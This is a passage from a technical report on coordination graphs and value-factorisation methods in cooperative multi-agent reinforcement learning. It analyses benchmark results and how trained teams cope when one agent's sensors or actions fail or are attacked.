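Kang and colleagues built a two-step game for four agents to compare what the two kinds of graph can represent. Agent 1 first chooses between a state where the reward is always 7 and one where it depends on how many agents play B. They trained both methods for 5,000 episodes with random actions.

| Agents playing B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
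| True reward | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 8 |
| DCG | 1.32 | −0.89 | −0.77 | 1.41 | 5.89 |
| Non-linear graph | 0.19 | −0.12 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 8.02 |

DCG estimated the value of the risky state at 5.85 and the safe one at 6.91, so it chose the safe state and missed the reward of 8. The non-linear graph estimated them at 7.95 and 6.92 and correctly chose the risky state.

Kang and colleagues show that DCG's equations for this game have no solution. Another way to see this, derived for this report, is that when agents are interchangeable, a sum over single agents and pairs is a quadratic function of the number of agents playing B, and no quadratic passes through these five rewards. The closest quadratic, with all 16 joint actions weighted equally, gives 5.71 when all four agents play B. DCG's 5.89 is near that value, so more training wouldn't have helped much.

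The better model also makes the team depend on every agent. If one agent gets stuck on A in the risky state, the others' best response is to keep playing B, which earns a reward of 0.3. The response gap is zero, but the team would have earned 7 in the safe state. The risky state is worth choosing only if the chance of such a fault is below 13 per cent (calculated here).

### Results on harder tasks

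For larger tests, Kang and colleagues used the Multi-Agent Coordination (MACO) benchmark. In *Context-Aware Sparse Coordination Graphs*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2021) assembled it from classic coordination problems, which they made harder.

| Task | Agents | What the team has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Aloha | 10 | Send messages from islands without two neighbours sending at once |
| Pursuit | 10 | Catch prey in pairs, with a penalty for trying alone |
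| Hallway | 12 | Reach a goal together with one's own group but not with another group |
| Sensor | 15 | Scan moving targets, which pays only if at least two sensors scan the same one |
| Gather | 5 | Meet at the best of three goals, which only agents starting near it can identify |
| Disperse | 12 | Send enough agents to whichever hospital needs them |

The non-linear graph clearly outperformed DCG on the benchmark, and QMIX performed poorly. One version had three hidden units and checked all eight patterns. Another had four units and used an iterative search that checked at most four of the 16 patterns, with comparable results. The iterative search took 50 to 65 per cent less time than checking every pattern, and it also makes larger networks practical. With a limit of 16 patterns per decision, checking every pattern allows only four hidden units, and an iterative search with ten units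 did better. The learned values were within 20 per cent of the measured returns in every case tested.

### How one corrupted payoff affects healthy pairs

These experiments included only healthy agents, so we have to derive the effects of a fault from the formulas. Claims in this subsection without a cited source are our own derivations.

In the five-agent example, suppose agent 5's sensor fails but the agent still takes the right action. Its false encoding changes the payoff on edge 4–5 from 1 to −20. This lowers the first hidden unit's slope from 1 to 0.1, which also lowers the weight of the payoff between agents 1 and 2. Agent 2 then helps agent 3, for a true joint value of 3, instead of helping agent 1, for a value of 11. Because the fault didn't change agent 5's action, the healthy agents could have avoided the loss of 8, so all of it is response gap.

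If the same payoffs were simply added, agent 2 would help agent 1 whatever the value on edge 4–5, because 10 is more than 2. Splitting the agents in an ordinary coordination graph into separate groups confines false numbers to one group, but with a non-linear mixing network, false numbers in one group can still affect what agents in another group choose.

The size of this effect depends on the weights in the first layer. The weight of a payoff $q_e$ under a given pattern is

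$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial q_e} = \sum_k w_k\, c_k\, W_{0,ke}$$

If $q_e$ enters every hidden unit with the same sign, a fault elsewhere can change its total weight by a factor of at most $1/\alpha$, or 10 in the example. With mixed signs, the total weight can change sign. Suppose $q_e$ enters one unit with weight 1 and another with weight −0.5, and both output weights are 1. When both units have slope 1, the total weight is 0.5. If a corrupted payoff pushes the first unit below zero, that unit's slope drops to 0.1, the total weight becomes $0.1 - 0.5 = -0.4$, and the team starts to prefer joint actions that do badly on that edge.

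The mixing network also can't be trained to ignore implausibly high payoffs. The non-negative weights after the first layer, which make the search work, also make $Q_{tot}$ a convex function of the payoffs. As a payoff rises, each further point adds at least as much to $Q_{tot}$ as the one before, so the network can't level off the way a cap does. The team would have to limit the payoffs before they enter the network.

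The team can still plan around a known fault if it holds the faulty agent's action fixed under every pattern and the payoffs are correct.

*Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related design in which the communication graph shapes how all agents' utilities are mixed, including those of agents that received no message directly. A disturbed link can change how training assigns credit, but because the mixing is monotonic and keeps IGM, a change in the mixing weights alone can't alter which action an agent ranks first.

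### Keeping the edges whose payoffs vary most

Non-linear mixing keeps every edge and changes its weight, whereas Wang, Zeng and colleagues drop most edges altogether. Their method, CASEC, learns payoffs for all pairs but runs max-plus only on the edges that seem to matter in the current situation. It gives each edge the score

$$\zeta_{ij} = \max_{a_i} \mathrm{Var}_{a_j}\big[ Q_{ij}(a_i, a_j) \big]$$

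and keeps a fixed share of the edges with the highest scores. In the A/B/C game (8 if both agents play A, −12 if exactly one does, 0 otherwise), agent 1's payoff for A varies with its partner's action between 8 and −12, which gives a variance of 88.9. For B the variance is 32. The edge's score is therefore 88.9, while an edge with equal payoffs scores 0 (calculated here).

Wang, Zeng and colleagues support this choice with a proposition that gives a lower bound on the probability that two agents keep their actions after losing their shared edge. The bound rises as the variance falls. But it can't be correct as published (checked here), because dividing all utilities and payoffs by 10 changes no agent's action but multiplies the bound's main term by 100. Repeating this pushes the "probability" above 1. A weaker statement does hold. If the payoffs on an edge differ from each other by less than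 the best joint action's lead over the second best, removing the edge can't change the best joint action.

Learning the edges can also make training unstable, because errors in the payoffs distort the graph, and the distorted graph then affects how the payoffs are learned. CASEC builds its graphs from an older copy of the payoff network that is updated less often. On StarCraft, it also represents each action by a learned vector, so that every training example improves the whole network. Without these vectors, learning diverged on one StarCraft map.

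The table shows how many edges CASEC drops in each task and the final scores of four methods for choosing the graph. The first three methods use the same training penalty on payoff variance.

| Task | Edges dropped | All edges | Random edges | CASEC | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aloha | 80% | 49.9 | 37.1 | 49.4 | 25.3 |
| Pursuit | 70% | 4.76 | 4.72 | 4.83 | 4.75 |
| Hallway | 50% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
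| Sensor | 90% | 0.0 | 15.0 | 25.8 | 7.42 |
| Gather | 30% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Disperse | 60% | 8.02 | 7.71 | 8.57 | 9.45 |

CASEC's only large gain over the full graph is on Sensor. Elsewhere it scores similarly with fewer messages. Removing edges from a trained DCG on Sensor didn't change its performance, so the team was effectively acting on its utilities alone. On two StarCraft maps CASEC beat DCG by a large margin, but a full graph with the same action descriptions as CASEC reached a similar level after five million steps. On those maps, the main benefit of sparse graphs seems to be faster learning.

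### Choosing a graph that can be solved exactly

CASEC's graphs can still contain cycles, so max-plus may fail on them. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) notes that exact maximisation takes time exponential in a graph's treewidth, a measure of how far it is from being a tree, and is NP-hard for general graphs with cycles. In *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) ran 100 rounds of max-plus on complete graphs with random payoffs, with 1,000 random trials for each setting. As the team grew from 2 to 18 agents, max-plus found the best joint action less and less often.

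Their method, SOP-CG, allows only graphs on which the team can find the best joint action exactly. One version divides the agents into pairs, and the other connects them in a tree. A single tree can't represent every dependence in a long task, so the team chooses a new graph at each step, the one that promises the highest joint value:

$$G = \arg\max_{G'} \max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}; G')$$

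SOP-CG uses a classic matching algorithm to find the best set of pairs exactly. It builds trees one edge at a time, each time adding the edge that most increases the best joint value, so it may not find the best tree.

The extra maximum tends to select graphs whose payoffs are overestimated. To counter this, training compares each target with the highest value that any graph gives to the action taken, which limits the values of all the graphs. Without this correction, training sometimes collapsed on Pursuit.

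In a test game, agents belong to $k$ groups of three. Each agent that plays B reduces the reward by 0.5, and a group adds 2.5 if all three members play B. SOP-CG with trees reached the best possible return for every $k$ from 2 to 7, while DCG did poorly from $k = 5$ onwards. With seven groups, the learned trees ended up with 14 edges between members of the same group, the maximum possible for a tree.

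SOP-CG outperformed the other methods on three of the six MACO tasks. On Sensor, its return was more than twice that of the next best method. It also did better than DCG and CASEC on two StarCraft maps. However, performance depends on more than exact search. On Aloha, DCG reached a higher peak than SOP-CG when it used exhaustive search on a fixed graph that matched the task.

### Attention in place of payoffs

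Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep all the connections but learn how strong each should be. In their method, DICG, a network encodes each agent's observation as a list of numbers $e_i$. An attention module then computes how much agent $i$ should draw on agent $j$:

$$\mu_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_i^{\top} W e_j)}{\sum_{k} \exp(e_i^{\top} W e_k)}$$

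DICG uses these weights, which add up to 1 for each agent, to blend the agents' encodings over one or more rounds. It has no payoff tables and does not search for a greedy joint action, which is why *Deep Meta Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such methods as bypassing the usual decomposition. DICG instead trains a policy directly, together with a critic network that estimates how well the team is doing.

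One version, DICG-CE, uses the blended encodings to choose actions, so the agents must communicate while they act. The other, DICG-DE, uses them only in the critic, and each agent acts on its own history.

| Method | StarCraft 8m_vs_9m | StarCraft 3s_vs_5z | StarCraft 6h_vs_8z | Traffic junction, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCG | 55% | 85% | 10% | – |
| QMIX | 60% | 95% | 5% | – |
| Separate agents | 65% | 94% | 0% | 69.4% |
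| DICG-CE | 72% | 96% | 9% | 22.8% |
| DICG-DE | 87% | 99% | 0% | 82.2% |

In the traffic junction task, cars with very limited vision must cross without colliding. DICG-CE did slightly better than DICG-DE on the easy version, with 98.1 per cent success against 95.6, but fell far behind on the hard one. Replacing learned attention with equal weights lowered DICG-DE's success on the hard version from 82.2 to 72.0 per cent.

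This makes DICG-DE attractive where sensors may fail. If an agent receives a wrong observation during deployment, only its own action at that step changes, as in a QMIX team, and DICG-DE still benefits from a learned graph during training. In DICG-CE, a wrong observation enters every agent's blended encoding. With eight agents and equal scores, the faulty agent has a weight of 1/8. If its false encoding raises its score by 5 with every teammate, its weight rises to about 95 per cent, and the healthy agents' encodings have little influence (both consequences are derived here). Equal weights would prevent this but might reduce normal performance.

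### A faulty sensor can redraw the graph

If the graph stays the same, having fewer edges helps contain a fault. In SOP-CG's pairings, a faulty agent shares an edge with only one other agent, so its false numbers cannot reach the rest. But SOP-CG also uses the faulty observation to choose the graph. The examples in this subsection were derived for this report, and none of the four methods' experiments include a faulty agent.

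Suppose that eight agents use CASEC's criterion to keep 7 of their 28 edges. If agent 8's false encoding makes its payoffs vary more than everyone else's, the seven edges kept are all its own. The graph becomes a star with the faulty agent at its centre, and no two healthy agents share an edge. The full graph has 21 edges between healthy agents. A sparse graph can therefore do worse than a dense one, because the number of edges is fixed and each edge the faulty agent gains replaces one between healthy agents.

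A different sensor failure may have the opposite effect. If it makes agent 8's payoffs nearly equal, agent 8 loses its edges and the seven healthy agents coordinate without it. This protects them from its false numbers, but they also stop adjusting to what it does.

CASEC's use of variance gives some protection against isolated errors. In an otherwise flat row of nine payoffs, a single wrong entry has to reach 30 before the edge scores as much as the A/B/C edge. Wang, Zeng and colleagues found that ranking edges by the largest difference between a payoff and the two agents' utilities performed worst among the value-based criteria. They suspect that a maximum is more vulnerable to noise and estimation errors. The errors in their comparison came from learning, not from broken sensors.

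SOP-CG is most exposed to payoffs that are too high. Suppose that four agents have to form pairs, and that the best joint payoffs are as follows:

| Pairing | Correct payoffs | With agent 4's sensor faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 3–4 | 6 + 5 = 11 | 6 + 5 = 11 |
| 1–3 and 2–4 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 + 15 = 19 |
| 1–4 and 2–3 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

The fault inflates only the payoff between agents 2 and 4, but it also separates agents 1 and 2. If agent 4 can't contribute anything, the team gets 4 from agents 1 and 3 instead of the 6 that agents 1 and 2 could have earned together. SOP-CG's correction for overestimation doesn't prevent this, because it acts during training and the sensor fails afterwards.

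A team could reduce these risks by limiting how many edges one agent may have, or by changing the graph only when several observations in a row support the change. An edge limit would break up the star in the CASEC example, but it would not prevent the harmful pairing, because agent 4 has only one edge there. Waiting for several observations would help against brief faults but not lasting ones.

### Tests with missing links and noisy sensors

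The closest experiments use other kinds of learned graph. *GCS* (Ruan, Du and colleagues, 2022) has agents choose actions in sequence, and each agent sees the choices of the agents that precede it in a learned graph. Ruan, Du and colleagues trained ten agents to combine their resources to reach a target amount, then removed edges without retraining. They compared the learned graphs, which had about 28 edges on average, with a fixed graph that had the same number of edges and the same depth.

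| Edges removed | Reward with the fixed graph | Reward with the learned graph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3 | 41.6 |
| 1 | 44.0 | 41.3 |
| 3 | 40.7 | 40.9 |
| 5 | 36.9 | 39.4 |
| 7 | 30.8 | 37.9 |
| 9 | 29.3 | 36.0 |
| 15 | 25.8 | 30.5 |
| All | 26.2 | 26.1 |

The learned graph started out worse, but with nine edges missing it had lost only 13 per cent of its reward, compared with 35 per cent for the fixed one, possibly because its agents had already met many different graphs in training. Cutting off a single agent would remove a similar number of edges, since an agent in such a team has 5.6 on average and nine at most. But the test didn't cover the case where all the missing edges belong to one agent, and false information may do more harm than missing information.

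In *SIGMA*, Li (2026) tested the effect of false information by adding random noise to every agent's observations in StarCraft. On the map 5m_vs_6m, HYGMA, an earlier method that regroups the agents as they act, won 96.88 per cent of battles without noise and 0.25 per cent at the highest noise level. QMIX fell from 79.87 to 11.87 per cent. On 8m_vs_9m, HYGMA stayed ahead of QMIX at the highest noise level, with 23.75 per cent against 16.25. Bad observations can therefore erase the advantage of dynamic groups, but they don't always.

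Li's own method, SIGMA, still had win rates of 66.25 and 94.37 per cent on the two maps. It groups agents with similar observations, averages their encodings within each group, and uses attention between groups. It updates the groups only periodically, and only if the new grouping passes a stability test, which is one way to keep a brief disturbance from changing the graph.

Li also found that the noise changed the values of agents in the same group in similar ways, although each agent's noise was independent. On 5m_vs_6m, the correlation was 0.308 within groups and 0.076 between them, and the difference vanished for random groups of the same sizes. Li attributes this to cooperation between the agents. Sharing an averaged encoding could produce the same pattern, because noise from one member then enters the values of all the others (our inference). Errors from a single faulty sensor would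 spread through its group in the same way, but more healthy members would dilute them more.

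## What happens to trained teams when one agent fails

Li's noise tests disturbed every agent's observations at once. Experiments with a single faulty agent show that one can ruin a trained team, but they seldom show why. Most use QMIX teams on SMAC, which normally win almost every battle but often win almost none after one unit misbehaves. Part of that drop comes from having one fewer useful unit, which would hurt any team. The rest is the response gap, which the healthy agents could have avoided by acting differently.

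### One faulty unit out of five

The first measurement comes from *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which trained a QMIX team on 2s3z, took control of one of its two Stalkers, and let the other four units follow their trained policies. The paper ran 500 battles for each way of choosing the Stalker's actions.

| How the faulty Stalker acts | Average reward | Battles won |
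|---|---|---|
| Normally | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Takes the action that QMIX rates worst for the team | 10.58 | 1.4% |
| Takes the action with its own lowest utility | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Follows a learned harmful policy | 9.39 | 0% |

The paper's abstract gives the normal win rate as 98.9 per cent instead of 99.8. The difference is four or five battles in 500, too small to affect the comparison.

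The learned policy lowers the team's reward by 10.6 points, and random actions alone lower it by 8.9. All the faulty teams lose nearly every battle, so reward distinguishes the four kinds of fault better than win rate does.

The researchers also let the Stalker's network keep choosing its actions and changed only its observations, to steer it towards the actions of a learned harmful policy. The team lost 10.62 points, almost as many as the 10.65 it lost when the researchers controlled the Stalker's actions directly. The changes totalled 8.3 on average across 96 observed features, which range from −1 to 1.

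### Why the lowest-rated action isn't the most harmful

The two middle rows of faults in the table look like separate attacks, but in a QMIX team they are nearly the same one (the argument is made here). If the other agents' utilities stay fixed, monotonic mixing gives

$$\min_{a_j} f_s\big(Q_j(a_j), \dots\big) = f_s\big(\min_{a_j} Q_j(a_j), \dots\big)$$

The action with the agent's lowest utility therefore also has the lowest joint value. The two rules can differ only when several actions tie, for example because the mixing network gives the agent a weight of zero. The rules produced about seven and five wins in 500 battles, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

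The learned policy did more harm than either rule. The team won about 12 in 1,000 battles under the two rules together, and none in 1,000 under two versions of the learned policy. The paper's explanation is that QMIX learns its joint values on the assumption that every agent acts greedily, so these values are inaccurate once an agent misbehaves.

Lee and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in their 2026 paper on interaction-breaking attacks. On the maps 8m and MMM, attackers that chose low-value actions often made units move back and forth, which does limited harm. The researchers attribute this to QMIX's values being unreliable for actions other than the best one.

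A second explanation, which is this report's inference, doesn't require any error in the values. Joint action-values assume good play after the current step, so the lowest-rated action is only the worst single mistake, whereas the learned policy is trained to do the most harm over a whole battle. The Stalker controlled by the learned policy hid until its team was almost dead, then walked towards the enemy and usually died too. Sometimes it lured teammates along with it. The experiment can't separate the extra harm caused by inaccurate values from that caused by planning ahead.

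Under both lowest-value rules, the Stalker walked out of the enemy's sight and stayed there, even after its team had lost. This left the other four units fighting five enemies. The experiment included no comparison team that started one unit short, so the fall to 1 per cent could come entirely from the missing firepower.

### QMIX compared with MAPPO

Factorisation itself may make teams fragile. In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared QMIX with MAPPO, which trains the agents' policies directly with the help of a central critic. They used two maps, 2s3z and 11m, which they made themselves and which has 11 marines on each side.

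In one test, small changes to the agents' observations lowered the score of each agent's preferred action. The changes apparently affected all the agents. In a second test, one agent became a "traitor" that followed a learned harmful policy, while its teammates kept their trained policies.

| Map and method | No attack | Corrupted observations | One traitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z, QMIX | 96.9% | 9.4% | 0% |
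| 2s3z, MAPPO | 100% | 65.6% | 0% |
| 11m, QMIX | 100% | 0% | 6.3% |
| 11m, MAPPO | 100% | 31.3% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only 32 battles. The 6.3 per cent on 11m, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that QMIX copes better with a traitor, represents two wins. A team that wins none of 32 battles could still have a true win rate of up to about 9 per cent (calculated here).

MAPPO's advantage under corrupted observations is much larger, with 21 wins to QMIX's 3 on 2s3z and 10 to 0 on 11m. The agents' networks have the same structure in both methods, so Guo and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the central network used in training. Another possible reason is that a QMIX agent often assigns similar utilities to its best and second-best actions, because one poor move usually does little harm if everyone plays well afterwards. A small error in the input could then reverse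 the order of the two actions. This second explanation is an inference that the paper doesn't test.

A third test reversed the sign of the highest 10 per cent of rewards in each training episode. No team won after this change, and some learned to flee from the enemy. The reversal corrupts the reward that all the agents share, so it isn't a fault in one agent.

In the later tests by Lee and colleagues, MAPPO has no consistent advantage over QMIX. Their strongest attack hides teammates from each other and changes their actions. Under this attack, undefended QMIX teams won 6.2 per cent of battles on 3s_vs_3z, 3.1 per cent on 2s3z and 7.3 per cent on 8m. Undefended MAPPO teams won 4.7, 11.3 and 4.7 per cent on the same maps, and MAPPO does not factorise its value function, so a team can evidently be fragile without factorisation.

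### Errors in one agent's observations

Lee and colleagues also corrupted the observations of one randomly chosen agent at each step, using the same general method as Guo and colleagues. On 2s3z, their QMIX team still won 58.3 per cent of battles, although each feature was changed by twice as much as in the earlier test. The 9.4 per cent that Guo and colleagues measured is therefore probably better evidence of what happens when every sensor is faulty than when only one is, though the two teams of agents were also trained differently.

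The results don't clearly show that SMAC makes teams look too robust to such errors, though there was reason to suspect it because a team can win some maps by memorising its moves. On 2s3z, corrupted observations reduced the QMIX team's win rate by 40 per cent relative to normal. On three SMACv2 scenarios, which also have five units a side but use random starting positions, the relative reduction was between 29 and 52 per cent (calculated here from the paper's win rates).

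Each error in these tests is chosen separately, which may understate what an attacker can do. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to generate errors that build on one another over many steps. They tested it mainly on single agents, including a deep Q-learning agent that normally scored 356 points in the video game Breakout. Errors chosen one step at a time cut its score to 34, and the linked errors cut it to 6.6. When the attacker had no access to the agent's network, the scores were 118 and 28, respectively.

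We can't tell from these scores how often a QMIX team would lose. But each QMIX agent also chooses the action with the highest learned value, and its recurrent network carries information from one step to the next. We infer that linked errors could accumulate in that memory, so a team that withstands separate errors may not withstand linked ones.

### Brief faults in VDN, QMIX and QPLEX teams

Lee and colleagues compared three factorisation methods on six SMAC maps in their 2025 Wolfpack paper. The faults in their tests lasted only four or eight steps per battle, after which every surviving unit worked normally again. The table gives the average win rates of teams without special training.

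| Method | No fault | Random faults | Trained attacker, one victim at a time | Wolfpack attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 95.6% | 77.8% | 73.8% | 44.1% |
| QMIX | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| QPLEX | 98.4% | 62.3% | 57.2% | 33.1% |

Random faults make a random agent take a random action at a random time. Yuan and colleagues' attacker, in the next column, has learned when to attack and which agent to target. The Wolfpack attack disrupts one agent and then the agents that help it.

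In the 2026 paper, the same group repeated the last two attacks on newly trained QMIX teams. The win rates, averaged here over the six maps, were 68 and 40 per cent, so the results are stable, at least within one laboratory.

In VDN and QMIX teams, both trained attackers make the victim take its lowest-rated action, except when actions tie for lowest. The attackers therefore differ in when they attack, which agents they target and how many agents they affect.

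The last of these explains much of Wolfpack's lead. Both attackers can disrupt the same number of steps, but Wolfpack can change several actions in each. It changes up to 10 actions per battle on 8m, compared with 4 for the other attacker, and up to 26 on MMM, compared with 8 (calculated here). On 3m and 3s_vs_3z, Wolfpack attacks only one agent at a time, as the other attacker does, and its lead isn't consistent. On 3m, the QMIX team won 31.0 per cent of battles against Wolfpack and 66.5 per cent against the other attacker. On 3s_vs_3z, it won 84.4 per cent against Wolfpack and 72.4 per cent against the other attacker.

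In 3m, a few bad steps cut the team's win rate from 99.2 to 31.0 per cent, even though no more than one agent was faulty at a time.

Battle replays on 8m show that a short fault can have a lasting effect. Normally, weakened marines fall back and healthier ones move forward to take the enemy's fire. In one battle, Wolfpack disrupted a marine at step 5 and its healthier teammates at steps 6 to 8. The first marine then came under concentrated fire and died, and the team lost.

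Wolfpack did more harm when it next attacked the agents whose utilities had changed most after the first disruption than when it attacked those nearest the first victim. This also suggests that healthy agents' responses matter. On MMM, the agents attacked next included the unit that would have healed the first victim.

### Is QPLEX more fragile?

QPLEX has the lowest win rate under all three kinds of fault. The comparison isn't quite fair for the two trained attackers, because each uses the values of the team it attacks, and QPLEX's values might be more useful to an attacker.

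Random faults avoid this problem because they don't use the team's values. Under random faults, QPLEX lost 36 percentage points, QMIX lost 20 and VDN lost 18. On 3m, the QPLEX team won 36.2 per cent of battles, the QMIX team 69.6 per cent and the VDN team 65.5 per cent.

The teams differ in how well their learned utilities work in the unusual situations that follow a fault. VDN and QMIX learn caution from exploring partners, which may help them there, though this is our interpretation. The best-reply property, which QPLEX's values need not have, is a poor explanation for the difference. It is useful only if the task's true values are monotonic, and the true values on a map are the same whichever method the team uses. Network sizes and training details could also have caused the difference, so it would be worth repeating the comparison with each method tuned separately.

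### When a unit is missing altogether

In their 2026 paper, Lee and colleagues also disabled one or two randomly chosen units, which then did nothing for the whole battle. In a separate test, every unit worked but started with less health. The table gives the results for QMIX teams without special training.

| Map | Allied units | No fault | One disabled | Two disabled | 10% less health | 20% less health |
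|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 3 | 96.0% | 0% | – | 56.3% | 1.7% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 3 | 99.2% | 5.2% | – | 89.0% | 2.1% |
| 2s3z | 5 | 97.6% | 0% | – | 80.7% | 33.0% |
| 8m | 8 | 92.8% | 13.3% | – | 54.3% | 0% |
| 1c3s5z | 9 | 98.8% | 80.8% | 35.4% | 85.3% | 66.3% |
| MMM | 10 | 98.6% | 51.0% | 1.0% | 87.7% | 39.6% |

On the four smaller maps, no method could win with two units disabled, so the paper gives no figures for them.

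On 2s3z, a unit that does nothing is enough to reduce QMIX's win rate to zero. The wandering and harmful Stalkers can't do worse than that, so we can't use their win rates to judge whether a hostile unit is more dangerous than an idle one.

The interaction-breaking attack supports the same conclusion. On 3m, 3s_vs_3z and 2s3z, it controls at most one unit's actions and hides that unit and its teammates from each other. QMIX won 0, 6.2 and 3.1 per cent of battles under this attack, almost exactly as many as with a disabled unit.

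The health test helps show how much of the damage comes from lost strength. In the simplest model of a firefight, every surviving unit deals damage at a constant rate, and an army's strength is proportional to its units' health and to the square of their number. Losing one of eight identical units then leaves $(7/8)^2$, or 77 per cent, of the original strength, while losing one of nine leaves 79 per cent and one of ten leaves 81 per cent. Reducing everyone's health by a fifth leaves 80 per cent, so the two tests should weaken the team about equally on the three larger maps. This comparison is this report's own and ignores differences between unit types.

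On all three maps, the team with less health won less often than the team with a disabled unit. Its win rate was 0 per cent compared with 13.3 on 8m, 66.3 compared with 80.8 on 1c3s5z, and 39.6 compared with 51.0 on MMM. So there is no evidence here that a motionless teammate confuses the others, beyond the loss of its strength. But the comparison is rough, because the disabled unit can still draw enemy fire and the team with less health is also in a situation it didn't train for.

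Faults also do more damage in battles than they would in many other tasks, because an army that falls behind then loses units faster. In level-based foraging, which has no enemy, corrupting one random agent's observations at each step lowered the success rate of a ten-agent QMIX team only from 97 to 89 per cent. The interaction-breaking attack, which affects up to half the agents' actions in this task, lowered it to 56 per cent.

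### How much could the teammates have avoided?

The response gap applies to a single step, but the same idea works for whole battles (this version was derived for this report). Let $W_0$ be the team's normal win rate and $W_f$ its win rate with the fault. Let $W^*$ be the highest win rate that the healthy agents could reach with the same fault. Then

$$W_0 - W_f = \underbrace{(W_0 - W^*)}_{\text{unavoidable}} + \underbrace{(W^* - W_f)}_{\text{avoidable}}$$

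$W^*$, the best win rate possible with the fault, is not known exactly, but the win rate of any team that copes better is a lower limit for it. On 2s3z, disabling one unit cut the QMIX team's win rate from 97.6 per cent to zero, while a specially trained team still won 81.7 per cent of its games. At least 81.7 of the 97.6 points lost were therefore avoidable. On 3m, the specially trained team's best win rate with two working marines was 25.0 per cent, so the avoidable loss could be anywhere between 25 and 96 points.

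The 2s3z figure and the finding that lost strength could explain the damage can both be true, because losing a unit turns an easy battle into one that the old plan can't win but a different plan still can. The best-reply property doesn't rule this out, since it applies only when a teammate recovers at once.

Guo and colleagues' experiment with a traitor gives a second estimate of how much of the loss is avoidable. They point out that ten marines trained by these methods beat 11 enemy marines almost every time on the standard map 10m_vs_11m. On 11m, ten healthy marines and a traitor faced the same 11 enemies, and QMIX won 6.3 per cent of battles. If the healthy marines had fought as a team of ten, they might have won nearly every battle and avoided almost all of the loss.

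This estimate depends on the traitor being no worse than an absent unit. The paper describes it as hiding behind the team while the others attack, which is consistent with that assumption, but also states that its behaviour influences the others' decisions. The team of ten had learned to fight without an eleventh marine, whereas the healthy marines on 11m had always fought alongside one and would have to notice that it had stopped helping before they could adjust.

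None of these studies was designed to isolate the response gap, so both estimates combine results from teams with different training. A cleaner experiment would put the same fault into two otherwise identical teams and retrain only one of them with that fault. It would also need a third condition, with the faulty unit missing from the start, to show how much harm the unit's behaviour causes beyond the harm of losing it. Win rate alone would be a poor measure on maps where all the results are close to zero. Larger teams or easier opponents would leave more room for win rates to differ.

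### From one fault to another

A team that handles one of these faults well may handle another badly. In the 2026 tests, the QMIX team on 3s_vs_3z won 66.7 per cent of battles against Wolfpack but only 5.2 per cent with a disabled unit. The QMIX team on MMM won 29.5 per cent against Wolfpack and 51.0 per cent with a disabled unit.

The broadest evidence comes from Li and colleagues (October 2025), who ran 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks in robotic manipulation, drone control, traffic lights and power grids. They tested six kinds of observation fault, six kinds of action fault and one kind of change in the environment. Half of the observation and action faults affected every agent slightly, and the other half affected one agent more strongly.

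Robustness didn't carry over reliably between these conditions. A policy that withstood noise in every agent's actions could fail when one agent's observations were noisy. Teams that performed better without faults also tended to be more robust to mild disturbances, but this relationship weakened as the disturbance grew, so a team's normal win rate does little to predict how it will perform when an agent fails badly.

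The study covers three learning methods, MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO (a relative of MAPPO for agents with different roles). MADDPG coped better with action noise, and the other two coped better with errors in observations. None of the three factorises its joint value, so the study doesn't show which faults VDN or QMIX would handle best. But the results suggest that a factorised team that copes with one kind of fault may not cope with another.

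Ordinary training settings also affected the results, and in 9 of the 18 tasks they mattered more than the choice of learning method. Sharing one network among all the agents, a common practice that DCG also follows, could make teams less robust. The influence of settings is another reason to be careful with comparisons such as the one between QPLEX and QMIX, where a difference in settings could be mistaken for a difference between factorisations.

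None of the studies in this section tests QTRAN, Weighted QMIX or a coordination graph, and none tests false messages between agents. The disabled-unit test would suit DCG especially well because it could show how much of the avoidable loss a team recovers by planning around a known fault.

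## Training factorised teams against faults

The team that kept winning on 2s3z with one unit disabled had trained against a simulated attacker. Other teams train with random faults. Both approaches usually keep the same networks and learning rule and change only the team's experience. Both work well on StarCraft maps, although a team that has learned to handle one attack may still fail against another.

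### The attacker as part of the task

Lee and colleagues proved that a fixed attacker turns one cooperative task into another, so VDN, QMIX or QPLEX can train against it without modification.

A variant of the A/B/C game, worked out here, shows what the attack changes. Suppose that agent 2's motor jams on B with probability $q$ and that nobody notices before acting. The team now chooses intended actions, and their expected reward is

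$$\tilde{R}(a_1, a_2) = (1-q)\, R(a_1, a_2) + q\, R(a_1, B)$$

With $q = 0.25$, the game becomes:

| | Agent 2 intends A | Agent 2 intends B | Agent 2 intends C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 3 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | −9 | 0 | 0 |

A/A is still the best plan, but it is worth 3 instead of 8. If the motor jams more than 40 per cent of the time, B/B is better. Training on the altered game can teach the team which plan suits the risk, but it can't teach agent 1 to respond to a jam in the step when it happens, because the table lists only intended actions.

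The set of values that each factorisation can express also stays the same. With random play, VDN gives agent 1 an average of −7 for A and −3 for B, and gives agent 2 an average of −5 for A and −4 for B. Both agents avoid A, as they did in the original game, and miss the reward of 3. The jams make the table slightly easier to fit because agent 2's intention matters only when its motor works, which shrinks the errors of the closest sum by a quarter.

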